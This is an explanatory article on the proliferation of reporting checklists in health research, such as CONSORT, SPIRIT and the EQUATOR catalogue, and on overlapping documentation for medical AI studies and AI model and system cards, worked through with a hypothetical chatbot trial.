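# The multiplication of reporting checklists in health research and in AI documentation

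## What reporting guidelines and AI model documents are for

A reporting guideline lists what researchers should state when they publish a study. Medical researchers began writing these guidelines in the 1990s because published reports of clinical trials often lacked facts that doctors or other researchers needed. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now publish documents that serve a similar purpose by describing how a model was built and tested, and they too can choose from several templates.

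### What a reader loses when a report is incomplete

In a randomised trial, investigators use chance to decide which patients get which treatment, so that the groups differ at the start only by luck. Someone must generate an unpredictable sequence of assignments, and someone must hide that sequence from the staff who enrol patients until each patient is in the trial. Trialists call this second step allocation concealment, and it fails easily. Suppose a clinic keeps its assignments in numbered envelopes, and a doctor who believes in the new drug holds the next envelope up to a lamp. If it contains the drug, the doctor enrols a patient who is likely to recover, and if it contains the placebo, a frailer one. After a few months, the drug looks better than it is, even though the sequence was random. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, the companion to a guideline for trial protocols, lists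 see-through envelopes as a weakness, along with envelopes that staff can open and reseal.

If researchers report only that their trial was "randomised", readers cannot tell whether a central computer or a doctor made the assignments. Papers like this were common. In a review of 122 trials of depression treatments, only one report gave any detail about the randomisation (cited in Moher, Simera and colleagues, 2008, *Helping editors, peer reviewers and authors improve the clarity, completeness and transparency*).

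Researchers have estimated how much poor concealment distorts results by comparing trials that had proper concealment with trials that did not. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, reviewed 41 studies of this and other trial flaws, and put the "ratio of odds ratios" for poor concealment at 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 0.97). An odds ratio is a standard measure of a treatment's effect, and here values below 1 favour the treatment. So where well-concealed trials find an odds ratio of 0.80, poorly concealed ones find about 0.74. This exaggeration is modest, and smaller than the roughly 20% that Moher and colleagues quoted in 2008 for badly reported randomisation.

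It is also an average, so it is little help in judging a single trial. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, compared adequately concealed trials with all others, including those whose reports were unclear, and got a similar figure, 0.90. The bias seemed larger for subjective outcomes. But a gap in the report does not prove a flaw in the trial. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, note that the protocols of some trials show adequate concealment even though the published reports don't mention it. The reader of an incomplete report may therefore trust the trial too much or too little, and has no way of knowing which.

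### The parts of a guideline

CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) grew out of this problem. It appeared in 1996, building on proposals that two groups had drafted in 1994, and its developers have revised it three times since, most recently in 2025. Its core is a checklist of items to report. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) contains 30 numbered items and a flow diagram in which authors account for participants from enrolment to analysis.

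Item 18, on concealment, covers the "mechanism used to implement the random allocation sequence" and any steps the investigators took to hide that sequence until they assigned the treatments. Its examples are a central computer or telephone service, and numbered, opaque, sealed containers. Item 17 covers who generated the sequence and how, and Item 19 covers whether the people who enrolled and assigned the patients had access to that sequence.

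A line in a checklist is too short to show how much detail is enough, so CONSORT also has a long explanation document that gives the reason for each item and examples of good reporting. Under item 18, Hopewell and colleagues reprint six passages from published trials. One is a single sentence about numbered, opaque, sealed envelopes. Another describes a team that lined its envelopes with aluminium foil so that nobody could read them against a light, wrote each participant's name and date of birth on the outside, filmed the sealed envelopes, and had a second researcher watch the tapes. The document then gives the reasons and evidence for the item and explains the difference between concealment and blinding, which people often confuse. Concealment protects the sequence until assignment and is always possible, whereas blinding keeps people from knowing afterwards who received what and is sometimes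 impossible.

An extension adds or changes items in an existing guideline to suit a particular design, method or specialty, and authors use the two together. The *CONSORT extension for the reporting of randomised controlled trials conducted using cohorts* (CONSORT-ROUTINE) covers trials that use existing groups of patients or routinely collected data. Such a trial may not need envelopes to conceal the allocation sequence, because the sequence can be stored in the database. The extension therefore replaces the example in the item on allocation concealment (item 9 in CONSORT 2010), numbered containers, with a sequence embedded in the cohort or database. It leaves the neighbouring items on sample size and sequence generation unchanged. Other extensions cover trials that randomise whole groups of people, the reporting of harms, or abstracts.

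### Who writes, lists, endorses and checks

Guideline developers are mostly volunteers from the field, including statisticians, trial investigators, journal editors and sometimes patients. Many choose the checklist items through a Delphi survey, in which experts answer repeated rounds of questionnaires and revise their answers after seeing the group's, until they agree. A meeting usually follows to debate the unresolved items.

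The EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the QUAlity and Transparency Of health Research) catalogues reporting guidelines. It began as a project with British funding in 2006, according to *Strategies to improve the quality of reporting nursing research*, and held its launch meeting in London on 26 June 2008, when more than 80 guidelines already existed. Its founders wanted a central library, training for authors and editors, help for guideline developers, and regular audits of what journals published. *Transparent and accurate reporting increases reliability, utility, and impact of your research* (Simera, Moher and colleagues, 2010) asks developers to tell the network their plans to avoid duplication, but EQUATOR is not a licensing body, and some teams ignore the request.

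A journal endorses a guideline when it states that it supports or requires it, and requiring it is the stronger commitment. The 2019 article *Study reporting guidelines* examined the instructions that five prominent journals give authors, including the BMJ, the Lancet and the New England Journal of Medicine. All five required CONSORT for randomised trials, and four referred authors to EQUATOR's database for other kinds of study. Thousands of journals worldwide endorse one or more of the major guidelines, according to *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals*.

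The author then writes the paper, notes on the checklist where each item appears in the manuscript, and uploads the checklist with the submission. An author who leaves an item out should explain why. Depending on the journal, an editor or peer reviewer may compare the checklist with the manuscript line by line or only confirm that it was included. Simera and colleagues urge journals to instruct reviewers to use the guidelines, and warn that "endorsement does not automatically translate into adherence". Adherence here means the extent to which the published paper contains what the guideline covers, and a completed checklist provides only the author's own account of that.

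### Complete reporting and good research

A trial can satisfy every CONSORT item and still be a bad trial. A methods section might include the sentence "We pinned the random list to the clinic wall, where the enrolling doctors could read it." This describes the mechanism and discloses that the doctors had access to the sequence, as items 18 and 19 require. CONSORT has done its job by exposing the failure to conceal the sequence, and readers know to discount the result. Its developers do not prescribe correct methods, and Hopewell and colleagues state that it is not a quality assessment instrument, though they invite readers to use it when appraising a report. The checklist can help readers identify which decisions to examine, but they must then judge those decisions on their merits.

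Researchers still turn checklists into scores. In *Reporting guideline checklists are not quality evaluation forms*, Logullo, MacCarthy and colleagues (2020) object that nobody has agreed on a pass mark, so the same manuscript can count as well reported for a team that expects 70% of the items and poorly reported for a team that expects 80%. Reports with equal scores may also not be equally good. An author loses one item for leaving the word "randomised" out of the title and one for failing to describe allocation concealment, but only the second omission bears on whether to believe the result. Teams also differ in how they score items that are partly reported or may not apply.

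Logullo and colleagues treat a guideline as a minimum, so they consider a report incomplete if it covers less than 100% of the items. By that standard, it would be virtually impossible to find a good report in the published literature. For people who want to measure adherence, they recommend a separate evaluation form with its own scoring rules. The developers of TRIPOD, a guideline for statistical models that predict illness or its course, built one by breaking their checklist items into smaller questions with instructions for marking each. Few other guideline developers had done the same by 2020. Most studies of whether guidelines improve papers use percentages calculated by the researchers' own methods, which are best read as rough measures of completeness.

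### Model cards, system cards and safety frameworks

A model card describes what one trained AI model is for, how well it performed in tests, and where it falls short. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Google proposed the format in 2019, with headed sections such as "Intended Use" and "Ethical Considerations". *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) attributes the format's popularity to its adoption by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many readers of model cards are developers deciding whether to build someone else's model into their own product. Google still uses the format. Google DeepMind's online index, *Model cards*, has more than fifty entries, including one for Gemini 4 Argon that the company updated on 13 October 2026. The cards can be short. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, from August 2026, gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 and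 notes occasional slowness, but refers readers to the card for an earlier model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, for acceptable uses and the approach to safety evaluation. Cards can also change after publication, according to a notice in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026).

A system card covers the model as people use it, with its safeguards in place, and the safety tests that the developer ran before release. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), dated 1 September, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two forms of one model. Fable, the form for general use, has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A description of the model alone would omit these safeguards. In practice, developers and readers use "system card" and "model card" loosely, so a document's title is not a reliable guide to its contents.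 *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's document a "model card" of more than 200 pages. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) contains tests for malicious use and for loss of control, which on a strict definition belong in a system card.

A safety framework is a policy in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a given threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated 30 June, describes how the company applied its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic tested the model's level of risk in several areas, as the policy requires, and judged the "alignment risk" (roughly, the danger that the model itself acts against the intentions of the people in charge of it) to be very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Under its Frontier Artificial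 Intelligence Framework, xAI tested Grok 4.20 for capabilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The closest equivalent in medicine is the trial protocol, in which investigators commit beforehand to what they will measure. Developers write their own frameworks, although some laws now require them to have one.

### One document, many checklists

A single good checklist is easy to justify, but a trial report may have to satisfy CONSORT, an extension for the trial's design, another for its outcomes, and the journal's own instructions. AI developers similarly face many documentation templates, which are proposals published by academics, companies or lawmakers for what an AI document should contain. These templates differ in what they cover. Of the three that Puhlfürß and colleagues compared, only IBM's "fact sheets" had a place for describing how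 a developer keeps a model accurate over time.

When many checklists apply to the same document, each new one might draw out facts that the general one misses. Or authors might lose track of which checklists apply, fill them in carelessly, or pick the easiest. If the second effect is stronger, the remedy would be some form of consolidation, which means any attempt to reduce the number of checklists or the work of following them, whether by merging, limiting, ranking or linking them. A modest version is the crosswalk, a table that matches the items of one checklist to those of another so that an author can write one answer and use it twice. Health researchers have had thirty years to learn how multiple checklists work in practice, while the model card is seven years old.

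## How the number of guidelines grew

When CONSORT first appeared in 1996, health researchers had very few reporting guidelines. The EQUATOR Network's home page now offers a search of more than 700. The number has clearly grown a lot, but people have counted different things at different dates, and experts still quote one eight-year-old figure as current.

| Date | Number | What the number covers |
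|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 37 | Guidelines published since 1996 |
| 2009 | 81 | Guidelines that groups had developed by consensus |
| October 2011 | 191 | Entries in EQUATOR's catalogue |
| November 2017 | 385 | Entries in EQUATOR's catalogue |
| October 2018 | 405 | Entries in EQUATOR's catalogue |
| About January 2024 | 617 | Entries in EQUATOR's catalogue |
| January 2025 | 657 | Entries in EQUATOR's catalogue |
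| July 2025 | 672 | Entries in EQUATOR's catalogue |
| Late 2026 | More than 700 | Entries in EQUATOR's catalogue |

The 2006 count of 37 guidelines comes from an early survey of guideline authors. *Reporting guidelines used varying methodology to develop recommendations* (Schlussel, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) cites this survey as the start of the series. The count of 81 comes from a systematic review, *Describing reporting guidelines for health research* (2011), and excludes guidelines written without a consensus process. *Development of a Reporting Guideline for Trochim's Concept Mapping* gives the total of 617, and *Exploring ethical elements in reporting guidelines* (Faggion and Kohl, 2025) gives the two totals for 2025.

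EQUATOR's catalogue had 90 entries in September 2009 and doubled in size over about the next two years. Some of the added entries were probably older guidelines, which the network was still collecting after its launch in 2008. After 2011 the catalogue grew fairly evenly, by about 32 entries a year until late 2017 and about 40 a year from late 2018 to the start of 2025.

### What the catalogue counts

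Not every entry in the catalogue is a reporting guideline, because the EQUATOR Network accepted any paper that offered guidance on reporting, whatever its scope, format or method of development. The network also keeps its literature searches broad because authors use many different names for such guidance.

Schlussel and colleagues, all of whom had worked with EQUATOR, audited the 405 entries in the catalogue in October 2018. They excluded 13 that were not research articles in peer-reviewed journals and another 130 that did not fit their definition, which was a checklist, flow diagram or structured text developed to guide authors on the minimum to include in a paper. Of those 130, 29 dealt with collecting, managing, analysing or presenting data, and 25 with how to conduct research. That left 262 guidelines, or 65% of the entries. The audit's discussion section gives the excluded share as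 "nearly half", but it is 35% by the audit's own counts. The team's original definition also required an explicit method of development, but they dropped that condition after the first round because it held older guidelines to a newer standard.

If the same share held in January 2025, the 657 entries would include about 425 guidelines. This extrapolation is probably too low. Schlussel and colleagues mention that EQUATOR had added more than 140 entries by January 2023, all of which met the definition. If every later addition also met it and EQUATOR deleted nothing, there would be 514 guidelines in January 2025.

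The audit's count was still being cited as current in 2025. *Improving the completeness and transparency of protocols and reports of randomized trials*, an editorial published that year by Moher, Boutron and colleagues, the group in charge of CONSORT and SPIRIT (the guideline for trial protocols), cites the audit as evidence that 262 guidelines "exist" in EQUATOR's library. The library had grown by about 250 entries between the audit and the editorial.

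Growth by decade is also uncertain, because the audit's abstract and text give different counts. The abstract has 5 guidelines from the 1990s, 63 from the 2000s and 157 from the 2010s, while the text has 7, 82 and 172. The text's figures are safer to use, since they add up to 261, one short of the total, while the abstract's add up to 225. Even the text's figures understate the 1990s, because the team counted only the latest version of each guideline, which puts CONSORT, for example, in 2010.

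Catalá-López, Alonso-Arroyo and colleagues (2023) counted articles on reporting guidelines rather than the guidelines themselves. They found 662 in a search that ended in January 2021, well before the catalogue reached that size. Their count was higher partly because they searched developers' websites as well as EQUATOR's, and partly because developers often publish one guideline in several journals at once. The CONSORT group, for example, published its 2025 statement in five journals.

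### Why developers keep writing new ones

Most developers say they are filling a gap, and 242 of the 262 guidelines in the audit came with some justification. The gaps can be real. A group in Shanghai is preparing a guideline for animal studies of moxibustion, a Chinese therapy in which practitioners burn a dried herb near acupuncture points. Its members complain that published studies leave out the size of the burning column, the length of treatment and what happened to the smoke. No general checklist for animal research would include the size of the column. Medicine has so many specialties and techniques that this reasoning can justify a great many guidelines, and 105 of those in the audit each covered a single specialty.

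The easiest way to fill a gap is to extend an existing guideline. CONSORT had 10 extensions in 2015, and journal editors were already complaining about them. By April 2025, CONSORT had 32 extensions and SPIRIT had another 10, according to *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles* (Mayo-Wilson, 2025). Mayo-Wilson is an epidemiologist who helped write several of those extensions.

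An extension is official if the group behind the parent guideline endorses it or takes part in it, and unofficial if another team produces it alone. Schlussel and colleagues found 71 extensions. Their table lists 37 (52%) as unofficial, but their text gives 52% as the official share. Either way, the split is about even. In a random sample of the catalogue drawn in January 2025, Faggion and Kohl found that 9 of 27 extensions were unofficial, with one unclear, but 27 extensions are too few to show that unofficial ones have become rarer.

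The CONSORT and SPIRIT groups do not let other teams use those names for an extension unless they develop it together, but a team can publish extra items under its own name without permission. It can build on a finished checklist, and readers already know the parent guideline. This ease of starting has probably increased the number of extensions, though the counts alone cannot prove it. Finishing an extension can take years. The CONSORT-C team, which is developing an official extension for trials in children, ran a Delphi survey in 2009 and 2010, held its consensus meeting in 2014 and was still working on updates in January 2024.

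Registration could warn a team that somebody else is already working on the same subject. Only 13 of the 262 publications in the audit mentioned registering the project with EQUATOR or another service. The true number may be higher, because the auditors could not tell whether 188 of the projects had been registered. Registration is voluntary, and the register is not easy to use. In *Appendix O — Ideas generated from workshops and focus groups*, part of a thesis on reporting guidelines, Harwood records suggestions that EQUATOR make the register easier to find and search, and that journals require guideline developers to prove registration, as they do for clinical trials. It is uncertain whether more registration would have prevented many guidelines, since a developer who finds a rival project can still carry on.

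Developers also gain publications and citations. Guideline articles published between 1995 and 2013 averaged about 32 citations a year, and 332 journals had published at least one of the articles that Catalá-López and colleagues found. Some developers write the citation into the checklist. SCARE, a guideline for surgical case reports, includes an instruction to cite SCARE at the end of the introduction (*Surgical CAse REport SCARE guidelines*, 2023). The guideline dates from 2016, and its developers updated it in 2018 and 2020 (Agha, Franchi and colleagues, *The SCARE 2020 Guideline*, 2020). Further versions followed in 2023 and 2025, each a new paper to cite.

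Harwood lists asking authors to cite a guideline as a way to help other researchers discover it, which is a more innocent reason for the request. The rewards are documented, but the idea that they motivate developers is an inference, since developers who cared only about filling a gap would collect the same citations.

Old guidelines rarely disappear. Developers can replace their own work, and the 2025 versions of CONSORT and SPIRIT supersede all earlier ones, but only 17 of the 262 publications in the audit were updates, all of them official. Nobody has the authority to withdraw another team's guideline, and a team that has moved on to other research has little reason to withdraw its own. Extensions written for CONSORT 2010 stayed in circulation after CONSORT 2025 replaced it, and Moher and colleagues say only that they plan to contact the developers about updating them. The epidemiologists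 Kenneth Rothman and Charles Poole argued in 2007 that guidelines should have expiry dates. Schlussel and colleagues suggest that EQUATOR remove entries that are no use to authors and separate the remaining guidance from true reporting guidelines.

### What is in preparation

The EQUATOR Network's register of guidelines under development gives some idea of what will come next. *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* lists 34 projects, 15 of them registered since the start of 2024. *Reporting guidelines under development for other study designs* lists about 84 more, and observational studies have a separate page.

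Many of the subjects are narrow. Teams are working on guidelines for trials of dog-assisted therapy, for wastewater analysis and for the environmental outcomes of trials. Eight projects on the two pages have acupuncture in their titles, including two on adverse events and one on blinding. Four projects, all registered in 2025 or 2026, concern organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues that imitate organs. One covers preclinical experiments, one covers human clinical studies, one extends CONSORT to organoid-based trials, and one extends the World Health Organization's list of data for trial registration.

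However, the register is a poor forecast of how many guidelines will be published. It still has an entry for a "CONSORT 2022" update, which its developers published as CONSORT 2025. At least ten of the projects on the two pages, including a guideline for vaccine studies and another for research on scaling up health programmes, are also listed as finished in the EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines*. Other projects are years past their planned publication dates and may never finish. But the register also leaves out teams that never registered, and the audit suggests there are many.

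### The second wave: medical AI

Since about 2020, the fastest-growing branch has been guidelines for research on AI in health care. These apply to scientific papers, such as a report on a trial of software that reads X-rays, not to the model cards that AI companies publish. Kolbinger and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting guidelines in medical artificial intelligence*, found 26 guidelines published by 2023, 81% of them from 2020 or later. Silva, Canever and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency, accountability, and scholarly integrity*, searched up to May 2026 and named 42 frameworks.

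Silva and colleagues counted more kinds of document, so the difference of 16 does not mean that 16 new guidelines appeared in between. Their 42 frameworks include journal editors' policies on AI authorship, tools for judging the risk of bias in a study, and three older surgical guidelines, including SCARE, that added questions about the use of AI in their 2025 versions. In their whole review they found 69 instruments and policies, of which 20 were formal reporting guidelines in EQUATOR's catalogue and 25 were statements by publishers, institutions or regulators. They may also have missed some, since they searched only PubMed and EQUATOR's library and discarded most of the records with a scoring program that they had piloted but not formally validated.

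They attribute the mix to the time it takes to develop a formal guideline, typically 18 to 36 months. Editors who faced manuscripts written with chatbots from late 2022 onwards did not want to wait that long, so they issued policies and provisional checklists, and the consensus guidelines arrived afterwards. By May 2026, three of the nine frameworks specific to generative AI were formal EQUATOR-listed guidelines. Checklists have also started to share names. CLEAR can mean a checklist for AI in dermatology or a different one for extracting measurements from medical images.

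Even a recent count goes out of date quickly. Silva and colleagues reported that REFINE, a 2026 checklist for studies of large language models in medicine, was not in EQUATOR's catalogue. The catalogue now includes it, along with new guidelines for medical imaging datasets and for AI-based diagnosis in Chinese medicine.

### Longer checklists

Individual checklists have also become longer, which a count of guidelines does not show. Mayo-Wilson points out that the 1996 CONSORT checklist fitted on half a page and that its developers expected it to grow. The detailed checklist for CONSORT 2025 is 12 pages long, and the one for SPIRIT 2025 is 24.

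The comparison exaggerates the increase in what authors must report. The detailed version adds bullet points from the explanation document to each item, and the half-page list of 1996 had no such bullet points. Numbered items increased much less, from 25 in CONSORT 2010 to 30 in CONSORT 2025. Some of the new material came from existing extensions, such as those on harms and outcomes, which the developers incorporated hoping that authors would need fewer documents.

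The rest reflects changes in what researchers can share. In 1996 a journal article was often the only public record of a trial. CONSORT 2025 has a section on open science, which covers the trial's registration and where readers can find the protocol, data and statistical code. Mayo-Wilson welcomes that section but doubts that an article of a few thousand words can cover every item on the checklist. He wants the developers to say which items belong in the main text and which can go elsewhere.

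Some researchers are already calling for further additions. Faggion and Kohl checked 128 guidelines and extensions for items on ethical matters and found that 70% had none on either funding or conflicts of interest, while fewer than 10% covered data sharing. They want future updates to include all three, along with authorship. Each request is easy to defend because readers would want the information, but many journals already collect conflicts of interest on a separate form, so authors would have to report them twice.

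## How guidelines overlap, and what that costs an author

Two guidelines can cover the same fact in different words, so a count of guidelines doesn't show how much they repeat one another. To measure overlap, reviewers extract every item from every guideline and merge the items that mean the same thing into one list. They then mark whether each guideline covers each entry on the list fully, partly or not at all. In the resulting grid, the entries that most guidelines cover form a shared core, and those that only a few cover are specific to a particular field or kind of study.

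For the 2024 review that found 26 guidelines for medical AI research, two physicians reduced the guidelines' contents to 37 distinct entries: 7 on the clinical rationale, 11 on data, 9 on training and validating the model, 3 on critical appraisal, and 7 on ethics and reproducibility. Each physician then independently rated every guideline on every entry, making 962 judgements, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. An entry counted as fully covered if the guideline described it directly, with some details or examples, and as partly covered if the guideline only touched on it in general terms.

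Some entries, such as study design and model performance, recurred across the guidelines, while others appeared only in guidelines for particular fields or stages of research. Fewer than half of the guidelines had anything on moving a model into clinical practice, such as regulation, access or later updates. The reviewers also graded how each guideline's developers had reached consensus, but saw no clear difference in content between guidelines with different grades, or between general and specialty guidelines.

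The reviewers called an entry universal if it was recommended by at least half of all the guidelines, or by at least half of the nine with the most thorough consensus process. The second threshold is low, because an entry could meet it with the support of only 5 of the 26 guidelines. However, the reviewers left out any guideline that only reassembled items from older ones. Those guidelines overlap the most with others, so the grid probably shows less repetition than an author meets.

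### 704 items or 37

Zrubka, Kovács and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, found 704 items in 24 guidelines for medical AI studies. The checklists had 10 to 66 items each, and four guidelines written as continuous text had 4 to 19.

Zrubka and colleagues counted the smallest unit of text in each guideline as an item, whether a phrase or a paragraph, and did not compare the items' contents. Their 704 items are therefore unmerged, whereas the other review reached its 37 by merging items.

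The ratio of these two numbers, 19, is not the number of times each topic turns up, because only about 14 guidelines appear in both reviews and merged entries can be very broad. A single entry on input data, for example, could cover four of the items in CONSORT-AI, the CONSORT extension for trials of AI: which inputs were good enough to use, how the investigators obtained them, what happened to poor ones, and what part people played in handling the inputs.

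The 704 items include many that are not specific to AI. Zrubka and colleagues counted 49 items for CONSORT-AI, but most of those come from the parent checklist and only 14 are specific to AI. So are 16 of the 66 items in SPIRIT-AI, which covers trial protocols, and 28 of the 38 in DECIDE-AI, which covers early clinical tests of decision-support software. Without the general items in these three checklists, the total falls to 609.

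Still, the two results are reasonably consistent. Hundreds of items reduce to a few dozen topics, which suggests that the guidelines share a core set of topics but word them differently. In Zrubka and colleagues' review, 22 of the 24 guidelines were standalone documents and only two were extensions, which helps explain the overlap. A team that writes a standalone checklist for dentistry or urology has to start with the data, the model and the validation, as every other team did.

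The order of the items varies too. Nine of the 24 guidelines follow the sections of a research article, twelve follow the steps of building a model, and three follow neither. An author who has completed one checklist can't simply copy the answers into the next in the same order.

Neither review shows how much work is repeated for a single paper. Finding out would require picking a study and comparing the checklists line by line.

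### A trial of a health-advice chatbot

Suppose a team randomly assigns adults with high blood pressure to usual care or to a chatbot that answers questions about their medicines. The chatbot runs on a large language model (LLM), a kind of AI that generates text. At least four guidelines plausibly apply to this trial, and sometimes a fifth.

CONSORT 2025 applies to any randomised trial, and CONSORT-AI also applies if the treatment involves AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CONSORT-AI, added 14 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT. CHART, the Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool, covers studies of chatbots that summarise clinical evidence and give health advice. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues,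 2025) covers the development and evaluation of LLMs for almost any use in health care, including chatbots for patients. If the team used generative AI to help write the paper, GAMER applies too.

*Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications* (Huo, Collins and colleagues, 2025) can help authors choose by matching guidelines to research aims. It recommends CHART for health advice and TRIPOD-LLM for a wide range of other uses, with CONSORT as well for randomised trials. All four authors helped to write CHART, though they do say its scope is narrow. On their advice, the team might skip TRIPOD-LLM. But Gallifant and colleagues describe CHART as complementary to TRIPOD-LLM, their own guideline, so a cautious author, or one with a strict editor, would complete both. Mayo-Wilson writes that, for most trials, authors are typically advised to consult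 four or five documents.

The table totals the entries in three of the five checklists, counting lettered parts such as 1a and 1b separately. An entry counts as a repeat if the passage that satisfies an entry higher in the table would also satisfy it.

| Checklist | Entries that apply | Entries that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT 2025 | 42 | 0 |
| CONSORT-AI | 14 | 1 |
| TRIPOD-LLM | 43 | 21 |
| Total | 99 | 22 |

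CHART, GAMER, and extensions for particular outcomes or for non-drug treatments would add to this total. The team would already have needed SPIRIT and SPIRIT-AI for the trial protocol.

The number of TRIPOD-LLM entries that apply depends on how the author classifies the study. Gallifant and colleagues report 50 subitems in their text, but their printed checklist has 49 entries, each labelled with the research designs and tasks it covers. For an LLM evaluated in a health-care setting and used to answer questions at length, 43 entries apply. Some of these are conditional, such as the three that are needed only if people labelled data for the study. The paper also defines a task category for chatbots, but no checklist entry is specific to it, so someone reporting a chatbot study has to use the nearest category.

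About half of those 43 entries repeat CONSORT 2025 or CONSORT-AI. Many of these are administrative: funding, conflicts of interest, the protocol, registration, and access to data and code. Others cover the flow of participants, their baseline characteristics, the interpretation of the results, and the limitations. The entry on whether users have to handle the input data, and what expertise they need, is nearly identical to one in CONSORT-AI.

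Another nine entries overlap in part, such as the one on handling missing data. The remaining 13 are new, and include the sources and dates of the training data, prompt design, and ethical approval, which has no item of its own in CONSORT 2025.

So between a fifth and a third of the 99 entries repeat something. This is an estimate, because which repeats count as full and which as partial depends on how strict the reader is. Overlap with CHART might well be greater, since CHART covers the same chatbot and the same advice.

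### One fact in several places

The model's version is a good example of partial overlap. A chatbot can change while keeping its name, so a reader who doesn't know the version can't tell whether the results apply to the product now on sale.

CONSORT 2025 covers the software version only by implication. Item 13 calls for a description of the intervention detailed enough for others to replicate it, but even the detailed form of the checklist does not mention software versions. Item 5(i) of CONSORT-AI covers the version explicitly. Liu and colleagues explain that authors should also report whether earlier studies used the same version and whether it changed during the trial. Item 6a of TRIPOD-LLM covers the model's name, version and last date of training. For closed-source models, item 7c adds the date on which the researchers ran the model. The separate TRIPOD-LLM checklist for abstracts repeats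 the name and version.

One sentence can satisfy most of this: "Participants used Examplebot 2.1, last trained in March 2025, from June to November 2025, and the provider did not update it during that time." The author then enters that sentence's page number on several forms.

Writing the sentence takes a minute, but working out what belongs in it takes longer, because the author has to read all the entries side by side to see that one includes the training date and another includes changes during the trial. An author who assumes that "version" means the same thing in every entry will leave something out. GAMER covers the AI that helped to write the manuscript, so if the team used a different model for that, its version is a separate fact to report.

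Title requirements accumulate in the same way. Under CONSORT 2025, the title should include the word "randomised". Under CONSORT-AI, the title or abstract should state the use of AI and its purpose. Under TRIPOD-LLM, the title should include the LLM, the task, the target population and the outcome. An accurate title that covers all of this might be 26 words long: "Evaluation of a large language model chatbot that answers questions about blood pressure medicines for adults with hypertension: effect on missed doses in a randomised trial".

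Combining checklists can still leave gaps. TRIPOD-LLM has an entry on the settings that control how a model generates text, including the "temperature", which makes its answers more or less random. The entry applies to laboratory evaluations but not to the category for health-care settings. An author who selects only the health-care category will not see it, although another team could hardly replicate the trial without those settings. The general item in CONSORT 2025 arguably covers them, but the author would have to think of applying it.

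### When the parent checklist changes

An extension avoids repetition by relying on its parent guideline, but this causes problems when the parent changes. CONSORT-AI, for example, uses the item numbers of CONSORT 2010. Hopewell and colleagues recommend that researchers keep using the existing extensions until their developers have aligned them with CONSORT 2025. Silva and colleagues, who searched up to May 2026, list only the 2020 version of CONSORT-AI.

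An author who follows this advice finds that 12 of the 14 CONSORT-AI items now have the same number as an unrelated topic in the new checklist. The author can trace each item using the comparison table that Hopewell and colleagues published with that checklist.

| Items in CONSORT-AI | Topic in CONSORT 2010 | What that number means in CONSORT 2025 | Where the 2010 topic is now |
|---|---|---|---|
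| 2a (one item) | Background | Trial registration | 6 |
| 4a (two items) | Eligibility of participants | Data sharing | 12a |
| 4b (one item) | Setting | Data sharing | 11 |
| 5 (six items) | Interventions | Funding and conflicts of interest | 13 |
| 19 (one item) | Harms | Staff access to the allocation sequence | 27 |
| 25 (one item) | Funding | Baseline characteristics | 5a |

Inserting the six items on the AI system under the new item 5 puts the model version next to the authors' consultancy fees. An attentive author will notice the mistake, but software that merges the two checklists by number might not correct it.

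Renumbering doesn't solve the whole problem either, because CONSORT 2025 organizes some topics differently. CONSORT-AI puts access to the AI system and its code under funding, because CONSORT 2010 had no item on sharing materials. CONSORT 2025 has one, item 4, where access to the code fits much better. Item 19 of CONSORT-AI covers both how investigators looked for the AI's errors and what they found. CONSORT 2025 puts the methods for assessing harms in item 15 and the results in item 27, so an author has to split one answer between them.

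A careful author could work this out in an afternoon. But until the developers publish a new version, every team running an AI trial has to do the same translation, and teams may do it differently.

TRIPOD-LLM should not fall so far behind, because its developers planned to review it every three months and publish the current version online. But the checklist an author uses when planning a study may then differ from the one in force at submission. Gallifant and colleagues ask users to cite the version they followed.

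### Shared names

The names CLEAR and METRICS are both ambiguous. CLEAR can mean the dermatology checklist or the one for image measurements (radiomics). METRICS can mean a score for the quality of radiomics studies or a checklist for research on generative AI.

In both pairs, the radiomics instrument has more standing. Silva and colleagues put the radiomics versions of CLEAR and METRICS in their top tier, which is for guidelines that are listed in EQUATOR's catalogue and have a documented consensus process. They put the dermatology version of CLEAR one tier lower and described the generative AI version of METRICS as preliminary. A reader who looks up the wrong instrument may therefore misjudge both the study's reporting and how much agreement there was on the checklist. Silva and colleagues want authors who cite either name to specify which instrument they mean.

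Readers can also confuse guidelines whose names are only similar. CLAIM is a checklist for AI in medical imaging, MI-CLAIM covers clinical AI models in general, and MI-CLEAR-LLM covers studies of how accurate LLMs are in health care. Giving a guideline's full title and year would prevent most of this confusion and take the author little effort.

### What a general checklist misses

Despite this repetition, one general checklist would not be enough, because an author can satisfy a general item and still omit the detail that matters most in a particular field. CONSORT 2010 already had an item on describing the intervention well enough for others to replicate it, which in principle covered an algorithm's version and the quality of its inputs. But journal editors told Liu and colleagues that the trial reports they received often omitted such details.

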